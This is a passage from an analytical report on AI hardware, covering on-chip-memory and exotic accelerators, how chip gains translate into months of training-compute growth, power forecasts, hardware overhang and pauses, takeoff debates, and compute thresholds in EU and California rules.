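At 0.15 picojoules per operation, arithmetic uses about 150 W of the 700 W an H100 draws at peak speed. A device that used no energy for arithmetic but was otherwise the same would raise efficiency by a factor of less than 1.3. A large jump therefore requires hardware that reduces the energy used for data movement as well as arithmetic.

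### Chips with the memory on board

Cerebras and Groq avoid DRAM by storing a model's weights in SRAM, a fast memory made of the same transistors as the processor. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the energy needed to access a byte in SRAM at about a hundredth of that for DRAM. But SRAM takes up far more silicon per byte, so each chip can hold only a small part of a large model.

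Cerebras makes room for SRAM by keeping a silicon wafer whole instead of cutting it into dies. Its newest wafer has 46,225 square millimetres of silicon, about as much as 57 H100 dies, and 44 GB of SRAM. In August 2026 Cerebras (2026) announced the CS-4, a rack with three of these wafers. Groq uses ordinary dies with 500 MB of SRAM each and links 256 of them in a rack. Nvidia took over most of Groq's staff in a $20 billion deal and now sells the rack as the Groq 3 LPX.

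| Rack | Fast memory (TB) | Memory bandwidth (thousand trillion bytes/s) | Requests needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 20.7 | 1.4 | 456 |
| Groq 3 LPX | 0.128 | 40 | 4 |
| Cerebras CS-4 | 0.132 | 130 | 6 or fewer |

The last column repeats the roofline calculation with the number format each maker quotes: 4-bit for Rubin, 8-bit for Groq and 16-bit for Cerebras. An on-chip-memory rack can use all its arithmetic circuits with a handful of users, while a GPU needs hundreds. But the rack's memory is small. A trillion 4-bit weights take up 500 GB, which would fill four Groq or Cerebras racks and leave little room for the users' cached text.

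This hardware does generate tokens faster. Nvidia (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis measured 3,400 tokens per second on an LPX running Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion weights, with 100,000 tokens of context. Nvidia says this is four times as fast as the nearest alternative. Cerebras claims more than 4,400 tokens per second for each user on GPT-OSS-120B, which its own comparison puts at up to 30 times as fast as GPUs.

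Further increases in bandwidth may add little speed. Reading 31 GB of 8-bit weights 3,400 times a second uses less than 1% of the LPX's bandwidth, so the time needed to pass results between chips is probably what limits it.

Energy efficiency has improved much less. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute at Hot Chips* (2026), adding Groq chips to a Rubin system raises speed by up to five times for the most demanding users, but total throughput becomes less efficient as the Groq chips handle more of the work. GPUs remain better for bulk work because they use each DRAM read for hundreds of requests.

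Nvidia claims that Rubin and Groq racks together deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt of the older GB200. The figure is for a model with two trillion weights and a speed of about 400 tokens per second for each user, which is where GPUs do worst.

Nvidia's published specifications don't give the chip's power draw. *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* mentions an analyst's figure of 600 W, which its publisher, More Than Moore, could not confirm. If that figure is right, the chip performs 2 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, fewer than the H100's 2.8 trillion.

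Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the wafer in Cerebras's CS-4 uses the same silicon as its predecessor and draws twice the power for up to twice the speed. Peak operations per joule therefore barely changed. Cerebras says the CS-4 delivers up to ten times its predecessor's throughput per watt, but any tenfold gain must come from running the wafers closer to their peak speed on some workloads. Cerebras also gives only speeds that assume sparsity, so comparing them directly with a GPU's usual peak would overstate the CS-4's relative speed.

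None of this requires new kinds of cooling. Nvidia designed the LPX for the same power, cooling and 45°C coolant as its GPU racks. Cerebras's previous system drew about 23 kW, or at most 50 W per square centimetre of wafer. Doubling the power would bring the heat flux to about the level of a B300.

### Stacking memory on logic

Chipmakers can fit more memory close to the processor by stacking DRAM directly on top of it. Data then travels a fraction of a millimetre through vertical connections instead of centimetres across the package. Tom's Hardware reports that Cerebras plans to do this with the CS-6, two generations from now. New silicon for the CS-5 is due in 2027, so the CS-6 is unlikely before 2028.

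Some companies have instead put small processors inside the memory chips. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* cites figures from UPMEM, which makes such chips. A 64-bit operation on an ordinary server uses 3,010 picojoules, including 3,000 to move the data. On UPMEM's chips it uses 170, because moving the data takes only 150, although the arithmetic takes twice as much energy. This 18-fold saving is relative to a server that fetches every number from memory each time it is used. A GPU that uses each number hundreds of times already avoids most of that energy use.

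Shorter wires don't reduce the energy needed to read the memory cells themselves. *Sangam* (2025) describes an accelerator for language models that attaches arithmetic circuits to DRAM chips. Data access still accounts for roughly 80% to 95% of its energy, mainly for activating and reading rows of cells. Stacking can therefore cut the energy of memory access several-fold compared with distant memory, but a hundredfold gain would need better memory cells too. Stacked dies are also harder to cool, which limits how far makers can take stacking.

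### Analog and optical arithmetic

Analog in-memory computing leaves the weights where they are and does the arithmetic with electric currents. Each memory cell stores a weight as its conductance G, which is how easily current flows through it. If the input is a voltage V, the cell passes a current G × V, and the currents from all the cells on a shared wire add up:

output current = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + G₃V₃ + …

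One wire performs a whole row of multiplications and additions without fetching any weights, so the method reduces both data movement and arithmetic.

The energy used by converters reduces these savings. The rest of the machine is digital, so converters must turn every input into a voltage and every output back into a number. Each extra bit of precision at least doubles the energy the output converter uses. Conductances also drift with time and temperature, so a hot chip can lose accuracy.

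In 2023 IBM reported up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule from an analog chip with 35 million memory cells, about four times the H100's 8-bit figure. IBM's figure excludes some digital steps that the chip could not perform. IBM ran a speech-recognition network of 45 million weights on five such chips, using about three cells per weight. At that ratio, a model with a trillion weights would need almost 90,000 chips.

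In October 2025 a team led by Peking University reported that analog chips could reach 1,000 times the throughput and 100 times the efficiency of digital processors at the same precision. Those figures are projections. The team demonstrated high accuracy in solving equations with 16 × 16 matrices, while language models multiply matrices thousands of numbers wide.

Optical computing encodes numbers in the brightness or phase of light. The light passes through components that scale it by the weights, and a detector adds up what arrives. Carrying a number across the chip takes almost no energy because light does not have to charge a wire. But light is hard to store, and the components are much larger than transistors. The weights and intermediate results therefore stay in electronic memory, and every pass through the optics requires converting numbers to light and back.

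Lightmatter, an American company, published one of the most complete tests of an optical processor in April 2025. Its processor ran standard image and language networks at 65.5 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format, using 78 W of electrical power and 1.6 W of light. That is about 0.8 trillion operations per joule before counting losses in the laser, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100. The experiment showed that optical arithmetic can be accurate enough for real networks, but not that it saves energy. Many optical components also behave differently as their temperature changes, so they need steadier cooling than transistors do.

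Digital chips are also improving. *More than MACs* (2025) extrapolates data from 170 accelerators and finds that within a decade a digital multiplication could use no more energy than sending one signal across a synapse in the brain. An analog or optical chip four times as efficient as today's GPUs would lose that lead in about four years if GPUs improved by 40% a year.

### Thermodynamic, reversible and superconducting chips

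Thermodynamic computing uses the random thermal noise in transistors, which ordinary chips have to suppress. Extropic, an American start-up, builds circuits that produce random ones and zeros with adjustable odds. These circuits can be linked to draw samples from a probability distribution, which is how some image generators work.

In October 2025 Extropic's researchers calculated that such a machine could match a GPU on a simple image benchmark with about 10,000 times less energy. They modeled the full system rather than measuring one. Language models consist mainly of matrix multiplications, which these circuits don't perform, so developers would have to invent and train new models that work as well as today's language models. But the circuits use ordinary transistors, so existing factories could make them.

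Reversible computing recovers the energy stored in a circuit instead of turning it into heat. An ordinary chip connects each wire abruptly to the supply and ends up wasting all of the CV² it takes in. If the voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, much longer than the wire's natural charging time RC, the waste is only about:

heat = (RC ÷ t) × CV²

R is the resistance of the circuit. Raising the voltage ten times as slowly wastes a tenth as much energy, and the circuit can return the energy it doesn't waste to a resonator, the electrical equivalent of a pendulum. Logic that never erases a bit can in principle use less energy than Landauer's bound.

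The drawback is speed. A chip that runs at a tenth of the clock rate needs ten times as many circuits for the same throughput, and all of them leak current. The resonator must also lose very little energy in each cycle. Vaire, a start-up that develops reversible chips, demonstrated partial energy recovery on a test chip in 2025 and hopes for a 4,000-fold gain in the long run. If reversible logic works at scale, it would ease cooling more than any other method, because makers could stack many layers of logic without overheating them. But it would not by itself reduce the energy needed to read DRAM.

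Superconducting logic runs at about 4 K, where some metals lose all electrical resistance. Its switches use tiny pulses of current, and signals cross the chip with almost no loss, so moving data within the cold part also takes less energy.

Refrigeration offsets much of the saving. Removing one watt at 4 K and releasing it at 300 K takes at least 74 W, even with a perfect refrigerator. Landauer's bound is 75 times lower at 4 K, so the minimum including that refrigerator's power is the same as at room temperature. Real refrigerators need several hundred watts for each watt they remove, so counting only the chip's power can overstate its efficiency several hundredfold. Large models would also need either dense memory that works in the cold or many cables connecting the chip to warmer memory, and those cables would let heat in.

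### How much warning would there be?

The chips that have reached the market took about a decade to get there. AI Central's *Cerebras* dates the company's founding to 2016, and OpenAI first ran a production model on its hardware in February 2026. Groq was also founded in 2016, and Nvidia announced full production of the third-generation Groq chip in August 2026. Both companies used standard silicon factories and ran ordinary neural networks. Optical and superconducting chips would also need new manufacturing lines, and thermodynamic chips would need new models.

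Producing new hardware in large volumes takes even longer. Cerebras expects to deliver 600 MW of computing by the end of 2027, according to Reuters' *Cerebras launches new server chip, system designed to speed AI chatbots* (2026). That is about 2% of the 30 GW that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need.

Suppose a new kind of chip supplies 1% of new capacity, and the amount it supplies then grows tenfold a year while the amount from other chips grows 2.5-fold, the recent rate in Epoch AI's data. It would supply half of new capacity after a little over three years. During that time, its makers would need factory space, memory contracts, software and customers, all of which are hard to hide.

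There are reasons to expect less warning than this. A large company can shorten the last stage by buying a design that already works. The Cryptonomist's *NVIDIA pairs Rubin GPUs with groq lpu to cut latency, boost inference* (2026) dates the start of Nvidia's talks with Groq to Christmas Day 2025, eight months before full production. Nvidia has also added the chips to CUDA, the software that most AI developers already use, which removes one of the main obstacles for a newcomer.

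A company that builds chips for its own use can also keep them secret. Google ran its first TPU in its data centres from 2015 but did not announce it until May 2016. The V100's jump in 2017 came from a different arrangement of ordinary circuits and needed no new physics or factories. AI systems that help design chips may shorten the design work further.

These precedents make an unexpected severalfold jump plausible, especially in how fast a model answers a single user. They are weaker evidence for a hundredfold jump in efficiency, because Google's first TPU and the V100 removed overhead from arithmetic, and little of that overhead is left. The remaining large savings are in memory and wires, and a new design can only get them by changing how factories build the whole chip package.

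A secret breakthrough in ordinary digital circuits would be the hardest to anticipate, and Ho and colleagues' estimate does not rule one out. For more exotic designs, the first serious sign would be a measurement of tokens per joule on a large language model that includes the energy used by memory, converters and refrigeration. Even after such a measurement, a maker would probably need several years to supply a large share of the world's computing.

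## How far does a better chip move forecasts of AI capability?

A chip three times as fast as the trend predicted would bring the largest training runs forward by about eight months, and one ten times as fast would bring them forward by about 17 months. The effect on what AI systems can do is probably smaller, because algorithms also improve and developers use many of their chips for other things. If training paused, developers would make up some of the missed growth later, but probably not all of it.

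Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models, those trained with the most compute at the time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The largest training run it knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

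Epoch AI also breaks this growth into its parts, using models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out. Their training compute has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, a little below the fivefold figure, which covers only language models and starts later.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 | 1.50 to 1.91 | 40% |
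| Longer training runs | 1.53 | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the three factors multiply. Their product comes to only 3.6-fold growth a year because Epoch AI lacks some of the figures for some models. For models with complete data, the product grew 4.3-fold a year, close to the measured growth in training compute. Developers may also have used their chips about 10% more efficiently each year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left this factor out.

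Faster chips contributed least. If chips had stopped improving in 2018 and the other two trends had continued, training compute would still have tripled every year, though it would have taken much more money and electricity. The starting year affects the estimate for chip speed more than the other two. Counting from 2017, the year of the V100, chip speed grew 1.6-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold, presumably because the earlier start includes more of the switch to tensor cores.

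For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 large AI clusters from 2019 to 2025. They found that the 16-bit speed of the leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year, with more chips and faster chips contributing equally. The speed of company-owned clusters grew threefold a year if each is rated in its fastest number format. Training runs also lengthened 1.4-fold a year, and multiplying the two rates gives 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute, the same as Epoch AI's figure.

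### Converting a faster chip into months

If training compute normally grows by a factor of g each year, a one-off hardware gain of k is worth:

months gained = 12 × ln k ÷ ln g

This is the calculation AI Impacts used for jumps, applied to training compute and expressed in months. It assumes developers keep adding chips and lengthening runs at the same pace.

| Yearly growth in training compute (g) | k = 1.5 | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
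|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 months | 8 months | 17 months | 34 months |
| 4.2 | 3 months | 9 months | 19 months | 39 months |
| 2.7 (4.2 without longer runs) | 5 months | 13 months | 28 months | 56 months |

The last row matters because training runs cannot keep getting longer. Epoch AI earlier found that a run should last at most 14 or 15 months, because a run started later with better chips and algorithms would overtake a longer one. It now puts the limit at about nine months and expects frontier models to reach it around 2027. Unless developers compensated with more chips, growth in training compute would then slow, and the same jump in hardware would equal more months of growth at the slower rate.

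The trend already includes some improvement in chips, so k should include only the gain beyond it. A chip three times as fast as its predecessor from two years earlier is only 1.5 times as fast as expected, because the trend would have doubled the speed in that time. It brings training runs forward by three months, rather than the eight months implied by the full threefold gain. In 16-bit arithmetic, the B200 was about 1.3 times as fast as the trend from the H100 implied, which brings training runs forward by two months.

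The V100 was about four times as fast as predicted. It was 4.5 years ahead of the trend in chip speed, but a fourfold gain equals only ten months of growth in training compute at today's rate. Developers can get the same increase by buying more chips, and they have been doing so very quickly.

The right k also depends on which resource a developer is short of. The B200 improved on the H100 much more per chip than per watt. Its 8-bit speed per watt was 1.5 times the H100's after a year and a half. That is slightly less than the gain implied by Epoch AI's efficiency trend of 40% a year, so the B200 did not put a developer with a fixed power supply ahead of the trend. Any gain also takes time to raise total capacity, though a favoured customer could benefit sooner than the rest of the industry.

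### From compute to capability

Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase adds a similar amount of progress. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT. On a logarithmic scale, a threefold gain is about a quarter of a generation's increase and a tenfold gain is half.

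Algorithms improve at the same time. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which Epoch AI prepared for EPRI, an American electricity research institute, cites an estimate that developers of language models need only a third as much compute each year to reach the same result. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms make each operation three times as useful, "effective" compute grows 15-fold a year. With g = 15 in the formula, a threefold hardware gain equals five months of growth instead of eight, and a tenfold gain equals ten months instead of 17.

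Those figures are rough. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), citing the same research, reports that training efficiency doubles about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. Across that range, a threefold hardware gain equals four to six months of progress. Researchers also need chips to test new algorithms, so a better chip could speed up algorithmic progress, an effect the formula leaves out.

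DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, shows how large software gains can be. According to EPRI, it matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute. No single generation of Nvidia chips has increased 16-bit speed by as large a factor, although DeepSeek's researchers could also draw on later published work.

Labs spend only part of their compute on training runs. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes from press reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving users. Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and inference each use roughly a third of AI power across the industry. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

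New chips may go mainly to inference, especially if demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, as Epoch AI estimated in May 2026. This can still give users better answers, because reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) do better with more compute per question. But that improvement would not show up in training compute.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

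GPT-5 is a good test of whether training compute predicts capability. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 is the better model, but Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less training compute. It would be the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to follow the earlier trend. That is twice the total training compute of Grok 4.

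Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI found a better use for the compute. Pretraining teaches a model to predict huge amounts of text, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions or solve problems. Developers had usually used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. From around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, while requiring far less additional compute.

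In Epoch AI's rough example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training can use the new methods to get the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. By the formula, a tenfold saving is equivalent to 17 months of growth in training compute, without a new chip. Epoch AI cautions that the factor of ten comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

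OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time, the training data and the compute for experiments, and was under pressure from competitors to release a model soon. Because compute was one of the constraints, a better chip might have helped OpenAI build a larger GPT-5. Including experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, since its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

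Other developers showed the same pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while growth of fivefold a year would have allowed 56 times as much. The models that did follow the trend were often not the best, so the largest training run would have been a poor basis for forecasting capability. Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its rivals.

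Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would soon make up a large part of total training compute, and increasing it further would cost as much as increasing pretraining. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Its 2026 summary still lists Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run. Either the largest runs are growing more slowly or developers no longer disclose enough for outsiders to measure their growth.

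### Forecasts based on power

Forecasts of power demand have to assume a rate of improvement in chips, so they show what a better chip would change. EPRI's report uses this relation:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

If each year training compute grows fourfold, runs lengthen by 26% and chips become 40% more efficient, power draw grows by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3, a year. The power draw of the largest runs has historically grown 2.2-fold a year.

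Epoch AI's researchers assumed that, until 2030, training compute would grow 4.2-fold a year, the length of training runs by 10% to 20% a year, and energy efficiency by 33% to 52% a year. The lower efficiency figure is the average of two measured trends, 26% for a broad set of GPUs and 40% for leading AI chips. The higher figure adds a doubling, spread over five years, for the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training. The researchers then drew random combinations from these ranges and found that the power needed for the largest training run would grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, reaching 4 to 16 GW in 2030.

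The forecast is sensitive to efficiency because errors compound over five years. The table starts from 80 MW, the report's trend-line value for the beginning of 2025, and assumes that each year compute grows 4.2-fold and run length grows 15%.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in power | Largest run at the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.0-fold | 21 GW |
| 30% | 2.8-fold | 14 GW |
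| 40% | 2.6-fold | 10 GW |
| 50% | 2.4-fold | 7 GW |
| 60% | 2.3-fold | 5 GW |

If chips' energy efficiency improved by 20% a year, as it did for Nvidia's flagship chips between the V100 and the B300 in 16-bit arithmetic, the largest training run would need about twice as much power as it would at 40% a year. A one-off tenfold jump in efficiency would cut the 40% estimate from 10 GW to 1 GW if developers still trained the same models.

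Developers might well use more efficient chips to train larger models instead of saving power. The report warns that its three factors are not independent, and that a breakthrough in efficiency could lead to faster growth in compute rather than lower power demand. This would be most likely if power were already the limit on training. Similarly, if training runs stop getting longer, developers might build bigger clusters or accept slower growth. The report also leaves out limits on power supply, and describes the upper end of its range as less achievable.

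Pilz and colleagues reached a similar figure with a simpler method. They found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every 13 months, and extended that trend from xAI's Colossus, which needed about 300 MW in March 2025. By June 2030, the leading machine would need 9 GW, two million chips and $200 billion of hardware. The measured trend already includes efficiency gains of 34% a year, so the method needs no separate assumption about them, but it can't be used to estimate what would happen if chips improved faster.

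The two forecasts agree partly by coincidence. EPRI's starts from the much smaller load of a training run and grows faster. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. So far their projection looks too low. They projected 600 MW for June 2026, while Epoch AI's 2026 figures include a site Amazon built for Anthropic with a capacity of about 1.1 GW. However, a site can run many jobs at once, so this does not mean that anyone has used a gigawatt to train a model.

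### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang exists when developers could put a large amount of existing computing capacity to new use at once. The term has two common meanings. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses it for a world that already has enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when someone first writes the software for one. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses it for a situation in which labs could quickly make their systems more capable if they were allowed to, mainly by training with more compute. This second kind of overhang can be measured in factors of ten of training compute.

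The second meaning of "overhang" is central to arguments about pausing AI. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, illustrates the concern with a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can immediately train with far more compute than before, and extremely fast progress follows. If sudden progress is more dangerous than steady progress, the ban could do harm.

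Heninger found no precedent for a technology whose progress paused because of an outside cause, then rapidly returned to the old trend because its inputs had improved in the meantime. He examined several hundred graphs of technological progress and also checked technologies that governments had banned and later fully permitted. The closest case he found was the land speed record.

AI may be an exception. A reader of the AI Impacts blog objected that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, so nothing accumulates when that research stops. AI may instead be limited by compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone trains frontier models. This objection considerably weakens the historical evidence.

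The breakdown of training compute gives a rough idea of how much growth developers could recover after a pause. Suppose nobody trains a larger model for three years. Faster chips provide 27% of normal growth, so chip improvements during the pause would make up for about ten of the 36 months. If companies also kept adding chips at the usual rate to serve users, those chips would make up for about 14 more. The remaining third of normal growth comes from longer training runs, which would still take time after the pause ends. Developers could therefore recover up to 24 months of compute growth soon after restarting, leaving a delay of at least a year.

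That estimate could be too low if researchers find better algorithms during the pause. But the jump could also be smaller than estimated, because few engineers would have experience running the much larger clusters, and a strict pause might scare off the investors who pay for chips. A pause limited to frontier training would probably affect chip sales less, since the three labs mentioned earlier used less than a third of the world's AI compute in 2025.

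*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay criticising the case against pausing AI development, cites a recent chip shortage as strong evidence that a pause would not lead to a sharp jump in capabilities. A commenter replied that a three-year pause would allow three generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, so a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute. Nvidia's data-centre chips have improved much more slowly. Their performance per dollar rose 37-fold in about nine years, from the P100 to the GB300, or about threefold every three years.

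The essay also points out that some people think overhang makes a pause harmful on balance, while others think only that it makes a pause less effective than it seems. The calculation above supports the weaker claim. A pause that delays larger models by a year or more after the catch-up still gains time, but whether that time justifies a faster restart depends on how people use it and how dangerous the restart would be.

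Labs have some slack even without a pause. Pilz and colleagues estimated the computing speed that the largest training runs needed, using each run's total compute and length and assuming that it achieved 40% of peak performance. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned machines were consistently about ten times as fast as these runs required. A lab that devoted such a machine entirely to one run could therefore have moved about 17 months ahead of the trend, but it would have had less computing power for its experiments and users.

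### Would hardware make the arrival of AGI sudden?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews arguments, several of them about hardware, that progress will jump around the time AGI is developed. It finds none of them convincing but treats the question as open.

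One argument for a large effect is that humans have larger brains than other apes and have achieved far more, so a modest increase in computing hardware might also produce a large increase in ability. AI Impacts replies that evolution wasn't selecting for physics or engineering, so the comparison is weak evidence of what happens when people aim directly at those skills. It adds that if more hardware helped that much, developers would already be using as much as they could get. The fivefold yearly growth in training compute fits this reply well. Developers noticed that scale improves results, and they have been increasing it for years instead of leaving the gain until the end.

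Another argument is that training a model takes so much compute that the same machine can afterwards run a great many copies of it. Colossus, for example, had a peak speed of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Running at 10% of that peak, it could support two million simultaneous copies of a model that needs 200 billion operations per token and writes 50 tokens a second. The first AGI might therefore become a very large workforce almost immediately.

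AI Impacts argues that being easy to copy would not by itself make the first AGI a sudden jump, because all software is easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but it replaces players that were only slightly worse. Likewise, the change would be small if the first AGI replaced millions of copies of a nearly equal system. Easy copying can amplify a jump that has another cause, such as a much better algorithm. This argument depends on nearly equal systems already being in wide use, so it would be weaker if a lab kept its best models to itself.

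In a long written exchange in 2021, AI risk researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether AI progress will be continuous or sudden. Christiano expects fast but continuous progress, which his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* defined as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the economy, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable, and that investors will then put in money until the easy gains are gone.

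Yudkowsky doubts that progress has to be so orderly. He argues that humans gained abilities no other ape had even in a slightly weaker form, and that markets often overlook an approach until it suddenly works. He has compared AI to a nuclear reactor, where a tiny increase in the neutrons from each fission turns a dying reaction into a growing one.

Christiano and Yudkowsky differ about how capability depends on compute and ideas, and neither position requires a jump in chips. If Christiano is right, an unexpected tenfold gain in hardware would bring roughly a year's progress early. If Yudkowsky is right, the same gain might do little or might carry a system past a threshold years early, and no one could tell which by applying a formula based on past growth. Investment rushed into chips while AI was still well short of human ability, as Christiano would expect, but there could still be a threshold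 further on.

### When AI designs the chips

A better chip helps train a better AI, which might then help design the next chip. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three such feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems improve algorithms, training methods and data. In the chip technology loop, AI systems do the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also build the chips and factories.

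Forethought expects companies to automate the software loop first. That loop also has the shortest delays, because a new idea can take effect in the next model trained. A new chip design has to go through testing, manufacturing and installation, and even then it raises total capacity only gradually. Chip production has the longest delays because expanding it requires new factories.

The software loop could in theory speed up without any new chips. Finding improvements gets harder as researchers use up the easier ones, so the loop accelerates only if better software adds research capacity faster than improvements get harder to find. Forethought estimates that AI software efficiency doubles about every six months, and compared that growth with growth in the number of researchers. It concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster, by enough to make the loop accelerate once AI could do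 all the research.

Two physical limits would still slow the software loop. A fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments, and training each new model can take months. Forethought thinks that more efficient experiments and shorter training runs could get around both limits. But no one has yet fully automated this research, and the forecast extrapolates from a period when researchers also had more chips every year. Better hardware would ease both limits, so the chip loop could matter even if the software loop came first. *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes an "AI-technology" explosion, in which progress accelerates only when software and chip design improve together.

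Revenue from AI drives another feedback loop. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* supposes that a chip costs $2 an hour to run and does work worth $20 or even $200 in that time. Companies would then put trillions of dollars into making chips, and the revenue from those chips would pay for more. A weaker version of this is already happening. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This loop doesn't require AI that can design chips, but factories and memory makers limit its speed.

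Measured gains from AI-assisted chip design have been modest. Google reported in 2021 that a machine-learning system could arrange the main blocks of a chip in less than six hours, and has since used it for several generations of TPU. Other researchers have disputed how much better it is than conventional design software. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a coding system based on its Gemini models, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. It also found faster code that cut Gemini's training time by 1%, a gain worth about two days by the formula.

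Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that ordinary chips can still become about 135 times more efficient before they reach physical limits. If AI designers achieved all of that gain at once and power supplies stayed the same, training compute would rise by about as much as it does in three years at the current rate.

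## What do jumps in hardware do to rules on computing power?

As chips improve, the effect of a rule with a fixed number changes. A threshold on training compute gets cheaper to reach, so it covers more developers every year. A limit on the performance of exported chips leaves foreign buyers further behind with each new generation. Inspectors who estimate a site's computing capacity from its power and heat will underestimate it if they assume the chips are older than they are. Governments can update their numbers, but some aims call for a higher threshold and others for a lower one.

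*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why regulators took an interest in chips. Large amounts of computing power are easy to detect and count, governments can deny them to particular users, and only a few companies make the equipment. Better chips mainly make computing harder to detect, because the same work needs fewer chips and less electricity.

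### Thresholds on training compute

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model falls into the "systemic risk" category by default if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can also argue that the model doesn't belong in the category.

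California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. These developers must publish safety information about new models and report critical incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

The number of chips needed to reach a threshold is:

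chips = training compute ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds)

In two generations of hardware, the chip cost of reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP has fallen by more than half, or almost fivefold with a switch to 8-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, a 100-day run of that size needs about 93,000 A100s, 29,000 H100s or 13,000 B200s in 16-bit arithmetic. At Epoch AI's prices, and with a five-year life for each chip, the run uses up about $61 million of the A100s' value, $40 million of the H100s' or $26 million of the B200s'. Using 8-bit arithmetic on the B200s would halve their figure to $13 million. Servers, electricity and staff cost extra.

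Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶. Most of that growth would come from larger budgets and longer training runs, since faster chips account for only about a quarter of past growth in training compute.

Cheaper computing helps both small developers and the leading ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls these the access effect and the performance effect. If the price of computing falls to a third, a small developer can afford to train a model that only large companies could train before, but the large companies can now train a model with three times as much computing. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach a new capability first, and others reach it later. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude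 that governments should watch the leaders closely and prepare defences before others catch up, because a dangerous capability can't be expected to stay expensive.

### Does a 4-bit operation count as much as a 16-bit one?

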